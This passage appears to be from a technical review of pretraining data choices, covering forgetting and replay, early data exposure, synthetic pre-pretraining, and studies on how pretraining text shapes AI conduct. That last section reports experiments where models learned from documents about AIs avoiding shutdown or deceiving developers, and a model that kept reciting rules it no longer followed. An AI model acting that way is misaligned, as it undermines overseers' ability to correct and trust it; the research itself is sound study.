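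Developers who adapt someone else's model usually receive it after the learning rate has decayed and have to raise the rate again. Kotha and Liang therefore ask model makers to release a checkpoint from before the decay, as Li and colleagues did for their 1.9-billion-parameter model.

These rules are meant to minimize loss on the target text, but developers rarely want only that. When the learning rate fell throughout training, mixing lowered the loss on both FineMath and web pages. When the rate was constant or began to decay when FineMath was introduced, the loss on web pages usually rose as the loss on FineMath fell. The schedules that make the best use of valuable text therefore bring back a trade-off between the two corpora, and the developer of a general model has to decide how much web text to keep to limit the loss on web pages.

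## What early data leaves behind after later training

Loss on web pages rises when FineMath dominates the data at the end of a run, and it rises further when training moves entirely to a new corpus, as in most fine-tuning. How much the model retains from earlier data depends on the later training and on when the earlier text first appeared in training.

### How forgetting happens

While a corpus is in the mixture, its batches correct any change that makes the model worse at it. This correction stops once the corpus is removed. Forgetting begins slowly because the average gradient on the old text is close to zero at the end of pretraining, so a small step barely changes the loss on it. But as training on the new text moves the parameters further from where pretraining left them, the loss on the old text rises faster.

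Replay brings the correction back. An invented model with two parameters, x and y, shows why a small share of old text can be enough. Both parameters are best at 0 for the old text and at 1 for the new, but x matters a lot for the old text and hardly at all for the new:

loss on old text = 5x² + 0.5y²

loss on new text = 0.005(x − 1)² + 0.5(y − 1)²

Training on the new text alone eventually moves both parameters to 1. With 1% old text in the mixture, x settles at 0.09 and y at 0.99:

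| Parameter | Rise in old loss without replay | Rise in old loss with 1% replay | Cost of replay to the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5.00 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| y | 0.50 | 0.49 | below 0.001 |

Replay protects x almost completely and with very little downside, because the new text barely depends on x. It does not protect y, where the two corpora conflict.

Later training is likely to interfere with what a model learned earlier when the new text resembles the old text but has different content. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids* (2024), models memorised a small set of facts and then trained on other data. They forgot more of the original facts when the second dataset also consisted of facts than when it contained code, mathematics or chat.

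### How much 1% of old text protects

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured this protection in 1,500 fine-tuning runs at Apple. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 parts of the Pile. Each fine-tuning set had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the share of pretraining text mixed in ranged from zero to 5%. They measured each run when the loss on held-out target text was lowest, before overfitting set in.

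Their law for the loss on the old corpus is

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the model size and p is the share of old text. More target text means more forgetting, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit. B measures how well replay protects against forgetting, and it ranges from 263 for legal texts to 9,135 for mathematics exercises. The next table applies the law to fine-tuning sets of 30 million tokens. The values are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

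| Fine-tuning text | Parameters | Rise in old loss without replay | With 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| arXiv papers | 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| arXiv papers | 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Replay matters most for small models and for text unlike the web. In the larger model, nearly all of the rise in loss that remains with replay comes from the constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant one-thirtieth of the peak rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and undid part of the benefit of the decay. At that rate, even training further on the old corpus alone would have raised the loss a little.

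Mixing in old text for protection had little effect on the target loss and sometimes improved it. The protection also took very little old text. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens when it reached its best target loss. A longer run needs more, because a model trained many times on the same few old documents overfits to them too.

Bethune and colleagues' conclusion that including 1% of old text prevents forgetting is too strong for their smallest models. On arXiv papers, these models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and the chart's description implies that these runs already included the 1%. Loss falls so slowly late in pretraining that a modest rise cancels much of the progress. The experiments also stop at 30 million target tokens, far fewer than in mid-training, and they measure average loss, which could hide whether models forget rare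 facts.

### Models that look equal but forget differently

Whoever fine-tunes a model decides whether to replay earlier data. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked what the original developer can do in advance. In their experiments, a model pretrains on web pages, then trains on a specialised corpus, and finally trains on an unrelated one, as it might if a customer fine-tuned it. In the main version, a 135-million-parameter model pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, then trained on up to 300 million tokens about music, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry.

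The team varied how much of the music corpus went into pretraining, from none to one full pass. In the second stage, they trained every model on the whole corpus repeatedly until the loss on held-out music text stopped falling. All the models were then about equally good at music, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music in pretraining had kept more of that ability. A developer who compared the models only after the second stage would have missed this difference.

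The models that saw music early had also seen more of it in total, so the team ran a second version of the experiment in which every model saw the music corpus exactly once. The models differed only in how much of the corpus they saw in pretraining and how much in the second stage. Moving music to pretraining made the models worse at music after the second stage but better after the third. A difference in total exposure cannot explain this reversal.

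Feng and colleagues write that the best division of the music lies between the extremes, which follows if the developer cares about performance both before and after the customer's training. For retention alone, they report that the loss fell consistently as more of the music moved to pretraining, which favours moving all of it.

They then varied the learning rate and other settings in the second and third stages and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data that they tried. At one billion parameters, it helped for music and for Tulu 3, a broad modern set of instruction data, but made no noticeable difference to how well the model retained FLAN, an older instruction set, at a given loss on the customer's task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts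 of the network during training, gave a further gain at both sizes when the team used it in the second stage. Replaying web text in that stage helped the small models retain the specialised text, but barely helped the larger ones do so.

These results have less independent support than the number of documents suggests. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same kind of experiment and the same additional gains from dropout and replay. A student progress report by Feng, in *Resistance to Forgetting*, covers the mixing experiments in similar words. All three are probably accounts of one project. The progress report adds that music made up only 3% to 4% of the training mixture in runs where forgetting fell sharply.

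### A possible explanation

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple two-layer network in which each feature's strength is the product of two numbers, u and v, one from each layer. Some features are useful only for the specialised corpus. Others are useful for the rest of the data too, but at a different strength.

The gradient for u is proportional to v, and vice versa, so if both are zero, neither can grow. A model pretrained without the specialised corpus has no specialised features, so in the second stage it can improve only by changing the shared ones, and the third stage then reverses those changes. A model with early exposure has specialised features to build on, and the third stage does not change them because its text never activates them.

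This explains how two models can reach a similar loss in different ways, one much more fragile than the other. However, the result depends on features starting at exactly zero and staying there. Real networks start from random values and have many layers, so they can learn new features after pretraining. Early exposure may make that easier without being necessary.

The team also looked for the effect in OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They trained its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 examples from its instruction data. It forgot least on examples whose answers the original pretrained model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot those familiar to the pretrained model about a quarter as much as the others. This fits the theory, but it is only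 a correlation. Familiar answers may use common phrasing that no later training would disturb.

### Specialised text from the start

Early exposure might improve both retention and a model's performance on the specialised subject straight after fine-tuning. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested the second in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Most of them work at DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in the answer, and one also supervised Feng's project.

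Researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, 0.1% to 5% of those tokens came from a specialised corpus of 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant about 33 passes over the corpus. They then fine-tuned every model on that corpus until held-out loss stopped falling, so even the models without early exposure got as many passes over the text as were useful.

| Corpus | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
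|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

On music, the model with early exposure needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the ordinary model's result after 200 billion. As with other gains counted in tokens, the difference in loss was small, at 2%. Accuracy also rose, by up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music test.

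The smaller specialised model beat the larger general one only on proofs. Baek and colleagues estimate that training the smaller model costs more than fine-tuning an existing larger one, but that its lower running costs make up the difference after about a trillion tokens of use. For chemistry, the smaller model would save money but be clearly worse.

Early exposure to specialised text seems to help mainly by reducing overfitting. In fine-tuning, the held-out loss began to rise after about five passes. In pretraining, dozens of passes were tolerable because general text surrounded the specialised text, as in the experiments of Sedova and colleagues. Models with early exposure then needed less fine-tuning and so forgot less of their general knowledge. Replaying general text as 10% of the fine-tuning mix helped the model without early exposure, but it still did much worse than the model with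 early exposure and no replay.

Including data early helps less when the ordinary pretraining text already contains similar material. In small models that learned to translate from English to Japanese, including translations early lowered the final loss by about 2% when 10% of the ordinary pretraining text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% was.

### When it is better to wait

With a specialised corpus of 30 million tokens of music or fewer, early exposure helped less once pretraining reached 120 billion tokens, and in some runs it did harm. For the 30-million-token corpus, it worked better to train on general text for 180 billion tokens and then make music 1% of the last 20 billion. With 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even with this schedule.

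Baek and colleagues blame excessive repetition, but that cannot be the whole reason. Late introduction also beat a 0.1% share mixed in from the start, even though both repeated the data equally. A 1% share of 20 billion tokens and a 0.1% share of 200 billion are each 200 million tokens, or about seven passes over the 30-million-token corpus. With so few passes, what the model learned from the early ones may have faded before training ended.

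To predict when repetition turns harmful, the team fitted a law for the held-out loss on the specialised corpus after T pretraining tokens:

loss = C + A/T^a + G × T^g

The first two terms give the loss on the training copies of the text, which keeps falling. The last term is the growing gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text of the same kind. All the constants except A depend on the corpus's share. Unlike the law of Sedova and colleagues, this one can represent a loss that falls and then rises again. From runs with shares of up to 5%, it correctly predicted that a model with a 10% share would begin to overfit at about 70 billion tokens. Combined with a separate formula for the effect of fine-tuning, it also predicted that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens.

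### Whether the very first text matters

Some researchers have tried to give a model a better start by training it on artificial languages before any ordinary text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used sequences of matching brackets, reasoning that brackets, like clauses, must be opened and closed in the right places. Their one-billion-parameter model reportedly needed 33% fewer tokens to reach a given loss on English. The final loss was only about 0.6% lower, and the result came from a single run.

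Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages with three random seeds. They used four artificial bracket languages and two tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. After about 33 million tokens of brackets, each model trained on about 655 million tokens of one natural language. The table counts the results for the smallest models:

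| Natural language | Tokenizer | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| English | Gemma | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Five others | Llama | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Five others | Gemma | 2 | 13 | 5 |

If the brackets had no effect and each run were a coin toss, about 2.5 of the 20 combinations in each of the last two rows would gain in all three runs, and the same number would lose in all three. The results with the Gemma tokenizer are roughly at chance, while those with the Llama tokenizer are clearly better. One difference is that the team wrote each bracket as a number, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits. The benefit for English seems real in small models, but it does not extend reliably to other languages. Over 20 measures of grammar and vocabulary did little to predict which languages would benefit.

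Results from much longer runs conflict. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models began with 500 extra updates on brackets, followed in most runs by 21 billion tokens of pretraining. The brackets raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four pretraining mixtures. Starting with 500 extra updates on ordinary text instead made little difference, so the additional training does not explain the gain. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of training.

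Gains appeared only with artificial tasks that made a model better at retrieving something from much earlier in the text, such as a list of nouns. Grammar does not seem to explain the gains, since the scores did not consistently follow the models' ability to recognise grammatical sentences. The gains almost disappeared when the pretraining mixture contained no web pages.

In Stern and colleagues' fixed-compute comparison, however, training first on artificial text gave no advantage, even to an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, either on held-out loss or on a broad set of benchmarks. The models lost their ability to predict the artificial sequences once ordinary training began. Spreading the same sequences through the whole run preserved that ability but did not significantly improve the prediction of ordinary text.

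The two studies differ in their models, measures and comparisons, so both could be right. Yamaguchi and colleagues used larger models, added the brackets to a full budget of ordinary text, and measured benchmark accuracy averaged over the second half of training. But they ran most settings only once and did not test whether a different way of setting the starting parameters would have removed the gain, as it did in one of Stern and colleagues' experiments. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that benefits from other simple artificial tasks survive fine-tuning, but there is little reason to expect brackets to have a large effect in a long training run.

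### Code in pretraining or in instruction tuning

An earlier study asked the same question about code. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared an existing 2.6-billion-parameter Chinese model, trained on 100 gigabytes of text, with one they trained on similar text plus 50 gigabytes of Python. They tested both before and after instruction tuning. The general score below is the average of their tests of logic, law, science and analogies:

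| Code in pretraining | Instruction tuning | General score | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 35.4 | 47.0 |
| Yes | None | 37.9 | 50.5 |
| No | Text only | 34.1 | 45.2 |
| No | Text and code | 34.8 | 48.2 |
| Yes | Text and code | 34.3 | 52.5 |

One study concluded that code helps general reasoning more in pretraining than in instruction tuning. Adding code to pretraining raised reasoning scores by 2.6 points before tuning, while adding it to the tuning data raised them by 0.7. After tuning on text and code, however, the model pretrained with code scored slightly lower on reasoning than the one pretrained without it. It was still better at code tasks, including a much higher score for writing programs.

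Even the first gain is uncertain, because the model trained with code had more training data and a different tokenizer. The logic test scores also match eight and nine right answers out of 22, so a single question would account for almost half of the gain in the general score. The later experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues are better controlled, but most of the lead in reasoning also disappeared in them after a final stage of training on good data.

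### Why some effects last

After the first stage, the models were never trained on the artificial bracket languages again, whereas the specialised music corpus returned in a dedicated second stage. According to Bergsma and colleagues' account of weight decay, almost nothing of an update made in the first few hundred steps remains at the end of a long run. On this account, early text can have a lasting effect only if it changes how the model learns from later text, or if later training renews the effect.

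The experiments also differ in the amount of later training. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the final stage was about 2% as long as pretraining. The ranking of the methods appeared early in that stage and held to its end, but this does not show that the effect of early exposure would last through a stage ten or fifty times as long. The later training in the bracket experiments was that long, and the models forgot the brackets.

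Developers can also make a model more resistant to forgetting without changing its data. In the two-parameter example, performance on the old text suffers badly because the loss on that text rises steeply as x moves. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours parameters around which the loss stays low. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a short mid-training stage with this method reduced forgetting by 31% when an existing one-billion-parameter model later trained on mathematics problems.

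## Text that shapes a model's conduct

The pretraining mixture can also affect how a model acts, such as whether it insults people, helps with harmful requests or tries to deceive its developers. Developers deal with such conduct mainly in post-training, but several experiments have tested whether the choice and timing of pretraining text have effects that last through post-training.

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

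The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or disobey people, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models imitate the AI systems described in their training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some models were also trained on machine-written documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of their text. The AI acted as its developers would want in one set of these documents and did something harmful, such as avoiding shutdown, in the other.

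To measure conduct, the team had each model choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. When testing models before post-training, the team also stated in the prompt that the model was an AI. Post-training consisted of about two million example conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The next table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

| Text about AI | When the model saw it | Tokens added | Harmful choices before post-training | After post-training |
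|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | – | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | – | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Good conduct added | throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good conduct added | mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good conduct added | last 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad conduct added | throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
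| Bad conduct added | mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad conduct added | last 1 billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding text about good conduct at the very end worked almost as well as adding it throughout, with less than a tenth as much text. This is probably partly because the team raised the learning rate again for the last billion tokens, so the late text produced large updates to the model's weights. It is harder to explain why the same amount of text did less good in mid-training. The team trained only one model for each condition, so chance may account for some of these differences.

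Models that saw text about bad conduct late in training made more harmful choices after post-training than the ordinary model, while the model that saw it throughout made fewer. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes such conduct easier to correct in post-training.

The ordinary model chose the harmful action 44.7% of the time, which is weak evidence that web text gives models a tendency to misbehave, because a model answering at random would choose it half the time. The effect of removing text about AI is better evidence, but after post-training it shrank from 14 points to 4, or to 10 when the prompt again told the models they were AI assistants.

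The benefits may also be narrow. The team wrote about 2,800 documents around each scenario it used in these tests. The model trained throughout on documents showing good conduct also chose the harmful action less often in 1,503 scenarios without matching documents (9.6% after post-training, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary model), but those scenarios had the same format and covered similar dilemmas. Stories about kind and reliable AI characters were much less effective than the targeted documents.

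Further training on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions left the models' conduct about the same. But fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice made all the models misbehave more broadly, whatever their pretraining mixture. Models trained on added text about good conduct scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks.

### Whether the effect survives other post-training

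Later studies have had mixed results, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained models on documents about the principles that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow. The models behaved better on tests unlike the training examples, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear when post-training taught models to reason, and that there were no clear gains in more realistic tests.

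In another study, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behaviour. Whatever the number of examples, these models misbehaved less than models fine-tuned on the examples alone.

Baines and colleagues' own experiments show that a small amount of later data can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which both methods led to the same choice. In tests where the two methods led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning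 examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In the original examples, both rules fit every decision, so only the earlier documents could favor one over the other. After the change, the price rule still fit every decision, but the charter fit only 98%. The experiment therefore suggests that earlier text can determine which rule a model follows when the fine-tuning examples fit both, but has little effect when even a few examples contradict it. When asked about the charter, the model still recited and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change in its behavior.

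The documents also helped with rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate, but not reliably. After fine-tuning on five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The type of post-training also mattered. In a third model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run.

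### When to introduce safety text

Developers can also use pretraining to teach a model to handle harmful requests. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They supplemented the ordinary training text with harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and with conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some runs, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful text.

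The safety text entered at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and until it entered, the models saw only safe text. The team then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. They generated answers either in the usual way or with SafeBeam, a search that discards draft answers likely to lead to the warning tag. The table gives the start times that made the models safest:

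| Test | Usual generation | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | from the start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | from the start |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | from the start |
| Against prompts optimised to defeat the model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model recognising harmful text, and models that saw the tag from the start separated safe from harmful text most clearly. For the usual method, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns safety lessons more deeply after it has learned general language.

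The experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, because a later start also means less safety text. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter because more safety text did not consistently make models safer. But the middle start times would also produce the safest models if a moderate amount of safety text were best. Separating the two effects would require runs with equal amounts of safety text and different start times.

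Under the usual method, the model that never saw the safety text was the least safe after pretraining. This suggests that removing all harmful text backfires, but that model also missed the examples of refusals, which alone could explain the result. The safety text did not appear to reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the text was included from the start and 36.1% when it was never included. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%, perhaps because the rewritten pages restored facts that the safe text lacked.

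### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested raw toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total data.

Their explanation concerns how a network represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

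entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length one. Suppose the directions for toxicity and for medical vocabulary have a dot product of 0.8. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary. With a dot product of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large. In a tiny artificial model, rare concepts became less entangled as the team added more examples of them.

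The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the language models' activations. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% toxic text than for the one trained with none. This fits the explanation, but the team did not directly measure entanglement, the overlap between concepts, in the language models themselves.

To detoxify the models, the team used steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text. The table compares models trained with and without 10% toxic text. ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts for testing toxic output, scored from 0 to 100. The loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

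| Toxic text in pretraining | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

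The model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. However, medium and strong steering damaged its general predictions more than the clean model's. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because the two models' losses stayed close. Under weak steering, the model trained with toxic text did much better on ToxiGen and somewhat better on Real Toxicity Prompts. Even when the clean model was given medium steering, the weakly steered model trained with toxic text did better on ToxiGen, did about equally well on Real Toxicity Prompts, and had a lower loss.

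Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave a similar result. Afterward, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model with 10% toxic text scored 27.5 and 13.0. Their losses were again almost equal, at 2.71 and 2.73. Fine-tuning on example answers alone brought much smaller gains.

Steering worked best when 10% of the training text was toxic. Larger shares helped less, although even at 25% the steered model was less toxic than the steered model trained only on clean text. With the paired answers, 10% and 15% were about equally good. These figures apply to small models with short training runs, and the team recommends that developers find the best share by experiment.

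### Removing hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) aimed to keep a model from learning hazardous biology at all. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in mid-training. A milder version used a classifier to return harmless documents to the mid-training data. The team repeated remaining text to keep the total number of tokens the same.

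On questions that required the model to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, but still worse than the unfiltered model. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

Teaching the filtered models the removed subject was also hard. After 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text about it, they still had less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not supply the knowledge either, but it quickly reversed the effect of a post-training method that suppresses knowledge a model already has. Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, but the suppression method did, unless an attacker also fine-tuned the model.

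Even without filtering, the models had limited knowledge. The team stopped training at about 50% accuracy on the original multiple-choice test, where always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They therefore removed questions that models could answer without reading the question. Filtering may also be less effective for larger models. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more.

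### Removing knowledge or removing bad examples

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from many sources. A model may also need examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. To examine this, the team tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

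The results of Tice and colleagues complicate this distinction, because removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, though adding good examples to unfiltered text reduced them much more. Among models given good examples throughout, filtering lowered the rate of harmful choices from 9.2% to 4.2% before post-training. After post-training, however, the rate was 15.6% with filtering and 13.2% without.

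A developer who plans thorough post-training thus has a good reason to remove specific hazardous knowledge and a weaker reason to remove every example of bad conduct. A developer who releases a model without post-training has more reason to remove toxic text, because in Li and colleagues' experiments such text helped only after the model was later corrected. Removing knowledge also takes it away from legitimate users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes an alternative that confines such knowledge to parts of the model that developers can switch on or off.
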